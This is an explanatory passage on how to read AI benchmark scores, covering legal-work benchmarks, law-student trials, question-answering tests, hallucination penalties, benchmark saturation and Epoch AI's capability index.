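Artificial Analysis, another company that tests models, runs its own version, LAB-AA, on 120 private assignments from Harvey, five in each of the 24 areas. According to Artificial Analysis' *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led in July 2026 with 14.2%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 7.5%, and 13 of the 28 models completed none of the assignments.

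The company has since revised the test. An assignment now scores zero if the work contains a material hallucination, meaning an unsupported claim that would mislead a reader on a substantive point. Three models now judge the work instead of one, and Harvey has improved the assignments and requirements. The table shows results from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* at the highest effort setting. Muse is Meta's series of models.

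| Model | Release (2026) | All-pass score | Requirements met | Material hallucinations per assignment | Cost per assignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 8.6% | 90.6% | 0.03 | $13.67 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | September | 6.9% | 90.6% | 0.09 | $2.48 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September | 8.9% | 96.0% | 1.68 | $3.43 |
| Muse Wonder Full | October | 13.1% | 95.5% | 0.62 | |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 7.2% | 91.0% | 0.75 | $39.84 |
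| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 11.1% | 91.5% | 0.05 | $1.92 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 15.0% | 93.8% | 0.06 | $6.35 |
| Astra for Law | November | 20.8% | 94.4% | 0.03 | $7.33 |

Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 14.2% in July and Fable 5.2 scored 7.2% in November, but the two scores come from different versions of the test, so they can't show that the model got worse.

From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the all-pass score rose 6.4 percentage points and the odds of a perfect result nearly doubled. The share of requirements missed fell by a third, from 9.4% to 6.2%, and the cost fell by more than half. At medium effort, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 8.1%, about the same as GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort, for less than a fifth of the price.

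These figures also show that misses are far from independent. With 60 requirements per assignment, the formula would give GPT-6 Astra an all-pass score of about 0.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra about 2%. Both models scored far higher, but the all-pass score less than doubled from one to the next, while the formula predicts an eightfold increase.

Muse Spark 1.3 met more requirements than any other model in the table but completed fewer than half as many assignments as Astra for Law. It averaged 1.68 material hallucinations per assignment, and a single one reduces the score to zero.

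These scores are imprecise because there were only 120 assignments. The 95% interval is about 9% to 21% for GPT-6.2 Astra (standard error 3.3 points) and 14% to 28% for Astra for Law (standard error 3.7 points). Astra for Law's lead of 5.8 points over GPT-6.2 Astra amounts to seven assignments. By Wang's rule of thumb for paired results, the lead would need to be about seven points to be convincing. The 6.4-point gain from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra is borderline, while the 12.2-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Astra for Law is very unlikely to be chance.

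Changing the effort setting can affect a model's score as much as a new release does. GPT-6.2 Astra's score ranged from 8.1% at medium effort to 15.0% at maximum, a slightly larger difference than between the two Astra models at maximum effort.

### Why the November figures differ

People who followed the announcements in November 2026 could have found three sets of all-pass scores for the same models:

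| Version of the test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Astra for Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis (LAB-AA v1.1) | 8.6% | 15.0% | 20.8% |
| Vals AI (HLAB-Vals-1.1) | 7.1% | 16.3% | |
| Harvey's own, as OpenAI reported it | 4.6% | 14.6% | 16.2% |

The middle row comes from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) and the last from OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*. The evaluators gave the models different software and used different judges. For example, Artificial Analysis's original version supplied only a simple tool for running code, while Vals AI uses Harvey's tools for reading and writing office documents.

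GPT-6.2 Astra is the best general-purpose model on LAB-AA but twelfth in Vals AI's ranking, where Google's Gemini 4 Argon leads with 27.1%. Vals AI also doesn't apply the hallucination penalty, which probably explains much of the difference.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored substantially higher than GPT-6 Astra on all three versions, by between 6 and 10 points. Together, these results are stronger evidence than any one of them alone. However, Artificial Analysis and Vals AI each use 120 private assignments from Harvey, probably mostly the same ones, so an unrepresentative selection would affect both results.

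Faults in the test can also affect scores. Before Vals AI's latest run, Harvey removed 17 requirements that no answer could have met. If each belonged to a different assignment, one assignment in seven had been impossible to pass.

On hallucinations, OpenAI's announcement is less reliable than the evaluators' pages. Artificial Analysis lists Alibaba's Qwen4 Max at 0.36 material hallucinations per assignment and Claude Fable 5.2, at medium effort, at 0.56. Both are lower than the 0.59 for Claude Opus 5.5, which OpenAI describes as the best model from any other company. OpenAI also says that Astra for Law makes half as many such errors as the ordinary GPT-6.2 Astra. At the maximum setting it does, with 0.03 per assignment against 0.06, but that is only about four errors against seven, and the ordinary model also scores 0.03 at medium and high effort. OpenAI does have a large lead over its competitors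 on this measure. Fable 5.2 made about 90 such errors at its maximum setting.

### Legal Research Bench

Legal Research Bench requires the model to find the law itself, whereas LAB assignments come with the documents it needs. Fifteen practising lawyers wrote and reviewed 413 questions about US law, spending about four hours on each. The model can search the web and a database of court opinions, and it has up to three hours to answer. Each question's rubric has nine requirements on average, and an answer also fails if a cited source is invalid or isn't what the model says it is.

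One question is whether a haulage company in Virginia can stop paying for two refrigerated trailers that broke down. The company had chosen the trailers and leased them from a finance company, and their manufacturer went bankrupt. The haulage company must keep paying, because under Virginia's rules for this kind of lease, payments remain due once the customer has accepted the goods.

Claude Opus 4.8 cited eight valid sources but failed this question because it missed one of the 12 requirements. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 after 174 steps of searching and reading, but failed because it cited no sources.

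Claude Opus 4.8 did best of the 13 models that Drozdov and colleagues tested, with 42.9% of its answers fully correct. The models earned between 68% and 86% of the available partial credit, but they missed at least one of the most important requirements on 29.5% of questions. They did worst on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting court decisions. They got 20.4% of these fully correct, compared with 29.9% of the other questions.

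Newer models have since raised the best score above 50%. The next table uses the 5 November ranking from Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). That ranking covers 208 of the questions.

| Series | All-pass score of successive releases |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 40.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 48.1%, GPT-6 Astra 39.4% |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.7 38.5%, Opus 4.8 43.8%, Opus 5 55.3%, Opus 5.5 50.5% |
| Gemini | Gemini 3.1 Pro 20.7%, Gemini 4 Carbon 55.8% |
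| Grok | Grok 4.3 15.4%, Grok 4.5 38.0%, Grok 4.6 48.1%, Grok 4.7 47.1% |

Google's models improved the most. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 35 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026, and had 4.8 times the odds of giving a fully correct answer. Each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the small drops for Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 may be due to chance.

GPT-6 Astra's drop was larger than chance would usually produce. It got 82 questions right, compared with 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a gap of nearly nine percentage points. The newer model did less work per question, processing 1.5 million tokens compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.5 million, and cost about half as much. Drozdov and colleagues found that extra work doesn't reliably raise scores across models from different companies, but it may still explain a difference between two models from the same company.

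By contrast, OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra quotes Niko Grupen of Harvey, one of LAB's creators, who called the model "a significant quality improvement" over GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. But Grupen praised its handling of documents and drafting, and a model could well improve at those while getting worse at open-ended research. Harvey also builds products on OpenAI's models, so its view isn't independent.

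Scores near 50% don't show that models are worse researchers than lawyers, because Drozdov and colleagues didn't measure how often a lawyer would meet every requirement. In an earlier Vals AI study that did include lawyers, both legal and general-purpose AI tools matched or beat them on accuracy, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025).

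### A better model or better scaffolding?

OpenAI's *Introducing Astra for Law* (2026) describes the September version of Astra for Law as GPT-6 Astra with settings, tools and context for legal work. The main addition was a search index of more than 230 million web addresses containing US cases, statutes and regulations, along with instructions for legal analysis. Any difference between Astra for Law and ordinary GPT-6 Astra therefore comes from these settings, tools and context, not from separate training.

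OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with web search alone to Astra for Law on 200 questions from Legal Research Bench, with both at their highest effort. *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research* (Riley, 2026) reports that Astra got 38.7% of the questions fully right and Astra for Law got 54%. Even if the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point gain is about 6 to 25 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Better searching is a plausible explanation, because Astra for Law found 24% more of the reference cases on questions about case law.

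Astra for Law uses the same underlying model as the ordinary version, but its gain over that version was larger than the gain from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol on the same benchmark. A law firm that switched to it in September might have mistaken it for a new generation.

In November, OpenAI moved Astra for Law to GPT-6.2 Astra and reported a score of 53.8%. Vals AI ran that evaluation on the 208 test questions that it keeps private, and the new version got 112 right. OpenAI puts the September version at about 46% on the same questions, so the gain is about eight points. September's 54% isn't comparable because it comes from a separate set of 200 validation questions, which Vals AI licenses to others.

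The September version scored 54% on the validation questions but about 46% on the test questions. The test questions don't seem to be harder, since Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored within a point of their results on the full 413. The difference could be due to chance, as its standard error is about five points. OpenAI may also have used different settings, or refined its instructions using the validation questions, which would make the validation score too high. The test questions are a safer guide because developers can't see them in advance.

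On the test questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.4% with Vals AI's standard tools. OpenAI's legal scaffolding therefore added about 7 points in September, less than half the gain OpenAI had announced. The further 8 points in November can't be credited to the new model alone, because OpenAI had also enlarged the index by 34% and revised the instructions. Separating the model's effect from those changes would require a score for GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard tools, but Vals AI's ranking of 5 November predates that model.

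GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.8 points higher on LAB-AA with the legal scaffolding than without it. On Harvey's own version of LAB, OpenAI reports a gain of only 1.6 points. Both gains are small enough that they could be due to chance. The scaffolding is also likely to help less here than on Legal Research Bench, because LAB assignments supply the client's documents, which makes a better index of cases and statutes less useful.

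By 5 November, five general-purpose models had scored above 53.8% on the test questions using Vals AI's standard tools rather than specialised scaffolding.

Drozdov and colleagues ran a more drastic comparison by taking the tools away, which lowered all-pass scores by 22.5 points on average. The weakest model with tools, GPT-5.4-mini, got 12.6% of questions fully right, more than the 8.7% for the best model without them, Claude Opus 4.8. But the tools added 34 points to Opus 4.8's score and only 10 to GPT-5.4-mini's. Models get better at legal research partly by using tools better, so a gain can't always be divided neatly between model and scaffolding.

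### Trials with law students

Controlled trials suggest that later tools help people more with legal work than earlier ones did. Benchmarks don't measure this help because they test what a model produces alone.

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which 60 law students at the University of Minnesota drafted a court complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. Students were randomly assigned the tasks on which they could use GPT-4, and the graders didn't know who had used it. GPT-4 improved quality only slightly and inconsistently, and where it helped, the weakest students gained most. It reduced the time spent on every task, from about 12% on the memo to 32% on the contract.

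Schwarcz and other colleagues ran a larger trial for *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). In it, 127 students from Minnesota and the University of Michigan each completed six tasks, such as emailing a client, drafting a contract and analysing a complaint. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, a legal research tool that looks up sources before it answers (University of Michigan's Law Quadrangle, 2025).

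Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, unlike GPT-4 in the earlier trial. They also raised productivity, which combines quality and speed, on five of the six tasks. The significant gains ranged from 34% to 140% with o1-preview and from about 38% to 115% with Vincent.

The tools differed more on invented material. Students who used o1-preview produced deeper analysis, but some of their work contained made-up sources or facts. Those who used Vincent produced about as many made-up sources or facts as students working without AI. This fits the idea that looking up sources reduces invented citations, but looking them up doesn't eliminate the problem. Drozdov and colleagues cite earlier research in which commercial legal tools, which also look up sources, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries.

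Comparing the trials gives only indirect evidence of progress from GPT-4 to o1-preview. Nobody in the 2025 trial used GPT-4, the tasks had changed, and students may have had more practice with AI by then. Each combination of task and tool also had only about 42 answers, so results for single tasks are uncertain. A direct test would give some students the old model and others the new one, on the same tasks.

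Schwarcz has since co-written another study, with about 100 law students and newer tools. AI improved the students' overall performance by nearly 60%, and the recent tools led to better work than earlier models had, according to Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*. Using AI in the early stages did not weaken students' later understanding of the underlying legal principles. Practising lawyers might benefit less than students, especially if the least skilled still gain most, as they did in the GPT-4 trial.

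## How much have scores on question answering changed?

Answering a question can take three separate abilities: recalling facts, reasoning from them, and declining to answer when unsure. GPT-3 could recall a rule but not apply it. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) reports that, when prompted about the order of operations in arithmetic, GPT-3 correctly listed parentheses, exponents, multiplication and the rest, but then gave (1 + 1) × 2 as 3.

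Most tests combine recall and reasoning in one score. They don't measure whether a model can decline to answer when it doesn't know, because "I don't know" and an invented answer both score zero. Scores on these tests rose greatly between 2020 and 2024, while the rate of confident false answers fell more slowly and less steadily.

### MMLU, from 44% to 92%

Hendrycks and colleagues built MMLU from 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. Students collected the questions from free online sources, including practice questions for medical licensing exams. Some subjects, such as US foreign policy, mostly need recall, while others, such as elementary mathematics, need calculation. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

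Crowd workers without special training scored 34.5%. The expert level of 89.8% is an estimate, because no group of experts took the whole test. Hendrycks and colleagues used the accuracy of people at the 95th percentile of the original exams (about 87% in medicine) and made educated guesses where they had no such figures.

The three smaller versions of GPT-3 scored at the level of guessing, and the largest scored 43.9%. Its scores by subject ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry, and nine of its ten worst subjects involved mathematics or calculation. Kaliaperumal gives later models' scores as 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o and 91.8% for o1, the full version of OpenAI's first reasoning model.

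| Step on MMLU | Percentage-point gain | Fall in errors | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 42.5 | 76% | 8.1 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 2.3 | 17% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o to o1 | 3.1 | 27% | 1.4 |

The improvement from GPT-3 to GPT-4 is large on every measure. After the same correction for guessing as on SimpleBench, the odds of a correct answer rose about 13-fold. o1 scored only 5.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4, but it made 40% fewer mistakes.

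### What faulty questions do to the ceiling

MMLU has about 14,000 questions in its main test set, so the standard error of a score near 90% is only about a quarter of a point. Mistakes in the answer key matter more, because they lower the score a model can get by answering every question correctly. If 4% of the listed answers were wrong, o1 would have removed 56% of GPT-4's avoidable mistakes instead of 40%. A model could score above 96% only by reproducing some of the key's mistakes, through luck or because it had memorised them. A score near 100% would therefore suggest contamination.

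It's easy to overestimate how many questions are faulty. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, gives rates of invalid questions from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test. The chart labels these figures "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty. If so, reviewers confirmed 21 faulty questions in GSM8K, which has more than 1,300 questions in its test set. For MMLU, o1's score implies a rough upper limit of about 8% wrong answers in the key, unless o1 matched many of the key's mistakes.

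MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU from 2024, has more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo were one point apart on MMLU and nine points apart on MMLU-Pro, according to Stanford HAI. Scores on MMLU-Pro also depended less on the wording of the prompt. But by early 2026, the top 15 models all scored between 87% and 91.2%. GPT-5.2 scored 87.4%, lower than the 89.3% scored by o1, which came out a year earlier. With so many questions, that gap is too large to be chance, so either the two models were tested under different conditions or GPT-5.2 was slightly worse at this kind of question.

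### GPQA Diamond

GPQA consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that people outside the field couldn't answer them even with web search, according to *GPQA Diamond*, There's AI For That's list of developers' reported scores. The Diamond subset contains the 198 hardest questions.

Published figures for human accuracy on GPQA differ. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a results page that also describes the company's other tests, gives 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. Stanford HAI gives 81.2% for the experts who validated the questions. The 65% figure is probably for the whole GPQA collection and the 81.2% figure for the Diamond subset.

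OpenAI's first model to pass both baselines was o3, which the company announced in late 2024. The table combines scores from Stanford HAI, There's An AI For That and OpenAI. None of the three sources specifies whether the models used tools.

| Model | Date | Score | Approximate mistakes out of 198 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Late 2024 | 87.7% | 24 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 93.2% | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 94.4% | 11 |
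| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 93.6% | 13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 94.6% | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 96.0% | 8 |

From o3 to GPT-6 Astra, the score rose 8.3 points, errors fell 67%, and the odds of a right answer rose 3.4-fold. That is solid evidence of progress over nearly two years, but the changes within 2026 are too small to interpret. GPT-6 Astra, whose score has a standard error of 1.4 points, beat GPT-5.6 Sol by about three questions. The six models in OpenAI's September comparison, including Claude Fable 5.1 at 93.7% and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, were all within seven questions of one another.

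### Humanity's Last Exam, with and without tools

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder test in January 2025. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised it. Specialists in hundreds of disciplines contributed 2,500 questions (Stanford HAI counts 2,700), some multiple-choice and some with short written answers. Each question has a single answer that a grader can check but a quick web search won't find.

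Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). No individual could come close to that on the whole exam, since nobody is an expert in hundreds of disciplines. A model that scored 60% overall would have broader knowledge than any person but would still do worse in most subjects than a specialist in that subject.

When Humanity's Last Exam launched, the best model was o1, with 8.3%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 38.3%, according to Stanford HAI. If the two scores were measured under similar conditions, the gain was 30 points. The odds of a right answer rose almost sevenfold, while errors fell by about a third. Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. That was slightly too optimistic, since Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reached 48.4% in February 2026.

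Later scores are harder to compare because some models could use tools. Searching the web may turn up facts a model would otherwise get wrong, and running programs may prevent calculation mistakes. The first row below comes from There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, which doesn't specify which models had tools. The second comes from OpenAI's September comparison.

| Conditions | Scores |
|---|---|
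| Tools not stated, February to April 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro 44.4%, GPT-5.5 41.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 46.9%, Kimi K2.6 54.0% |
| With tools, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra 57.2%, Claude Opus 5 63.6%, Claude Fable 5 63.8%, Claude Fable 5.1 65.0% |

GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.5, but an unknown part of that gain may come from the tools. Comparisons within the second row are safer. Fable 5.1's gain of 1.2 points over Fable 5 is about one standard error, so it could be chance. Fable 5.1's lead of nearly eight points over GPT-6 Astra is much too large to be chance, even though GPT-6 Astra did better on GPQA Diamond.

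Artificial Analysis now also uses HLE-Diamond, a corrected set of 1,000 of these questions. Half test knowledge and half test reasoning, so separate scores for the two halves would show which ability had improved, which the original exam's total score can't show.

### SimpleQA and the difference between ignorance and error

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested factual recall alone. Their test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 questions such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). A second person answered each question independently, and the team kept only questions for which the two answers matched. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000, the team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty. For example, reputable sources gave different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the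 Naval Reserve.

The question writers also saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and at least one answer had to be wrong. This made the test hard, but it also biased it against GPT-4, so a later model could gain a little just by making different mistakes. Anthropic's models also scored below 50%, so the questions were hard for them too.

Graders mark each answer as right, wrong or not attempted. The first two rows below are Wei and colleagues' results. The rest come from Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a table of scores without web browsing, with the last column calculated from the other two.

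| Model | Right | Wrong | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024 test) | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% |
| o1-preview (2024 test) | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4o (later test) | 44% | 52% | 4% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% |
| GPT-5, fast model | 46% | 47% | 7% |
| GPT-5, reasoning model | 55% | 40% | 5% |

GPT-4o appears twice because its score differed by six points between the two tests. OpenAI may have updated the model in between. Comparing the 2024 figure with GPT-5's would therefore exaggerate the gain. In the later test, GPT-5's fast model scored only two points higher than GPT-4o, and its reasoning model only one point higher than o3. These gains are much smaller than those on MMLU between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The share of wrong answers changed more, falling by five points for the fast model and six for the reasoning model.

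Reasoning can also have a larger effect on how often a model answers than on its knowledge. GPT-4o mini and the small reasoning model o1-mini both answered between 8% and 9% of the questions correctly in the 2024 test. But o1-mini left 28.5% of the questions unanswered, compared with 0.9% for GPT-4o mini, so it gave fewer false answers.

Accuracy alone can be misleading because it doesn't distinguish wrong answers from questions a model declined to answer. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two later small models on SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it declined to answer the other 52%. When it did answer, it was right 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

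To decline at the right moments, a model needs some idea of how likely it is to be right. In some MMLU subjects, GPT-3's average confidence differed from its accuracy by up to 24 percentage points. Wei and colleagues asked newer models to state their confidence as a percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were right more often, but every model they tested this way was overconfident. They also asked o1-preview the same question 100 times. The share of runs that gave its most common answer was a much better guide than stated confidence, and roughly matched the chance that the answer was right.

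### Does grading encourage false answers?

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that models give false answers because of how they are pretrained and how people grade them afterwards. As an example, they asked a strong open model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

The first cause would exist even if the training text contained no mistakes. To produce only true statements, a model must be able to tell them from plausible false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model generates false statements at a rate at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting statements into valid and invalid. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it has barely seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should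 get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

Post-training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in such cases, but the usual grading discourages it. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average, so even a wild guess is better than declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam, gave no credit for declining.

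They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers, and setting a penalty to match. For a confidence threshold *t*, a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. The average score for a guess is then

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

which is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point, and with a threshold of 90% it costs nine. At one point per mistake, o4-mini would score −51 on SimpleQA and GPT-5-thinking-mini −4, which reverses their order on accuracy.

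The argument about guessing is mathematically sound, but it doesn't show how many false answers the grading causes. That depends on how much developers train their models to do well on these particular tests. Developers also seem able to reduce wrong answers without waiting for the tests to change. With GPT-5-thinking-mini, OpenAI cut them by about two-thirds from o4-mini's level and accepted slightly lower accuracy. Kalai and colleagues' proposal would mainly remove the penalty for that tradeoff.

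They also warn that search won't solve the problem, because a model still gains by guessing when its search fails. *HalluHard* (2026), a test of false claims in longer conversations, fits this view. GPT-5.2's reasoning model hallucinated at a rate of 53.8% on its own and 38.2% in the version that seems to have had web search. Claude Opus 4.5's rate fell from 60.0% to 30.2%. Both models' rates remained high, and for GPT-5.2 the search version did no better on legal cases, where invented citations are a familiar problem.

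### AA-Omniscience, where wrong answers cost points

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test from Artificial Analysis that penalises guessing. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. One asks for the energy content of coal coke to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8 million British thermal units per short ton, and "25" counts as partly correct. Models have no tools and are told to answer only if they are confident.

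The net score is the percentage of questions answered correctly minus the percentage answered wrongly, so it runs from −100 to 100. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested in 2025.

The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among the questions that a model *didn't* get right, which is different from its meaning in the SimpleQA table. GPT-5 got 39% right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it was wrong on about 49% of all the questions (81% of the remaining 61%) and its net score was about −10. Claude Opus 4.1 got slightly fewer right, 36%, but led the ranking with 4.8 because it declined to answer more often and so got fewer wrong.

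Soon afterwards Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a score of 13. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that the model's accuracy was 14 points higher than that of Grok 4, one of the two previous leaders on accuracy, but that hallucination rates stayed high. Gemini 3 Pro led mainly because it answered more questions correctly, not because it was better at declining questions it couldn't answer.

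The hallucination rates of OpenAI's models fell and then rose. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.1 was one of only four models out of 40 with a net score above zero in late 2025. Since no model in Jackson and colleagues' ranking got more than 39% right, GPT-5.1's hallucination rate must have been below about 64%, compared with 81% for GPT-5. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate in 2026 was 92%, though the effort settings differed. The rate covers only the questions a model doesn't get right, so a higher rate doesn't necessarily mean more false answers. A model that got 60% of the questions right and had a rate of 92% would answer 37% of all questions wrongly, a smaller share than GPT-5 did.

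GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its accuracy was four points higher, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). *AA-Omniscience* lists GPT-6 Astra's best net score as 44, apparently from before Artificial Analysis revised the questions. That is about 54 points above the −10 scored by GPT-5, which was released 13 months earlier.

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. On the new version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score of 46 means it answers about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which together imply that it gets about 59% right and less than 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 might be the better choice for someone who can check every answer, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be much safer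 otherwise.

Contamination doesn't seem to explain these results. Artificial Analysis has published some of the questions and kept the others private. 86 models scored almost the same on both sets, with an average difference of 0.2 points.

### How long do tests last?

Stanford HAI concludes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. The dates on which models reached the human baseline give a less regular picture:

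| Test | Released | Models reached the human baseline | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 2018 | 2019 | About 1 year |
| SuperGLUE | 2019 | 2020 | About 1 year |
| MMLU | September 2020 | Late 2024 | About 4 years |
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | Late 2024 | About 1 year |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Not by September 2026 | More than 20 months |

GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE lasted no longer than GPQA Diamond. MMLU lasted much longer, mainly because it was so hard for models when it came out, as Humanity's Last Exam was too. Five tests of such different difficulty can't establish a general trend.

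Reaching the human baseline isn't the same as saturation, either. When o3 passed the experts on GPQA Diamond, it still had 12 points to gain, and the test went on separating models for at least another year. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measures saturation directly for 60 benchmarks. Its index, as *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) sets it out, is

*S* = exp(−*R*²)

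where *R* is the gap among the top five models divided by the gap's standard error. If the gap is twice its standard error, the index is 0.02, and if the top models are level, it is 1. Saturation was widespread and increased with a benchmark's age, while larger tests tended to be less saturated. Once the researchers allowed for age, they found no significant link with how often other papers cited a benchmark.

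Replacing saturated tests makes progress look faster and more continuous than it would on any single test. Suppose the odds of a right answer triple every year. A model series that starts at 10% will then score 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% and 96% in successive years. The yearly gains are 15, 25, 25, 15 and 6 points, although the odds grow at a constant rate. If testers drop the benchmark at 90% and start a new one at 10%, readers see another steep climb instead of the final slowdown.

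Replacing a test with a harder one can also make models suddenly look incompetent. Around the end of 2024, o1 scored 91.8% on MMLU but 8.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, which has harder questions. Scores from a model tested on both the old and new tests are a starting point for putting the two on one scale.

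## Has progress between generations sped up?

Taken together, many tests show that progress has sped up. The best models improved about twice as fast after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024 as they had before, and scores from late 2026 show signs of a further speedup. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics and programming, however, so the pattern may not hold for common sense or law.

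Measuring whether progress has sped up takes several years of scores, and few tests stay informative that long. Models had saturated MMLU and most other tests from GPT-3's time before GPT-5 came out, so hardly any single test gives an informative comparison of the two. Researchers therefore have to put old and new tests on a single scale before they can measure the pace of progress.

### Joining tests on one scale

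Epoch AI calculates one such scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the results of more than 50 benchmarks. The method, which comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), is an item response model, which examiners use to compare students who answered different questions.

Each model has a capability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*. The expected score is a logistic function of the slope times the difference between the other two:

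score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, a model three units above scores 95%, and a model four units above scores 98%. The same one-unit improvement therefore adds 23 points at the middle of the scale but only 3 near the top, although it multiplies the odds of a right answer by about 2.7 in both cases. A benchmark with a steeper slope saturates sooner because scores rise from very low to very high over a shorter range of capability.

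The calculation can link tests of different difficulty only if some models took more than one of them. Suppose an old model took only an easy test and a new model took only a hard one, but a third model took both. Suppose also that both tests have a slope of 1 and the easy one has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50% | | 0 |
| Middle | 95% | 27% | 2.9 |
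| New | | 73% | 4.9 |

The middle model scores 95% on the easy test, which puts it 2.9 units above that test's difficulty. Its 27% on the hard test puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, which must therefore be 3.9. The new model is one unit above the hard test's difficulty, so it is 4.9 units more capable than the old model, although the two have no test in common.

A mistake in the link affects everything beyond it. If contamination had raised the middle model's score on the easy test from 95% to 97%, the hard test and the new model would both appear half a unit higher. Epoch reduces this risk by using many overlapping models and excluding those with results on fewer than four benchmarks. It also recalculates the whole scale as results come in, so a model's score can change without a retest.

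The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes the scale by scoring Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only the gaps between models' scores are meaningful, and there is no maximum score.

Those gaps are uncertain. In September 2026, GPT-4 had a score of 126.2, with a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and Claude Fable 5 had 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. A difference of a point or two between models usually means little. Some scores also come from developers, who may report only flattering results or train their models for particular benchmarks. Epoch runs its own tests and uses independent leaderboards, which limits selective reporting but doesn't limit training for the benchmarks.

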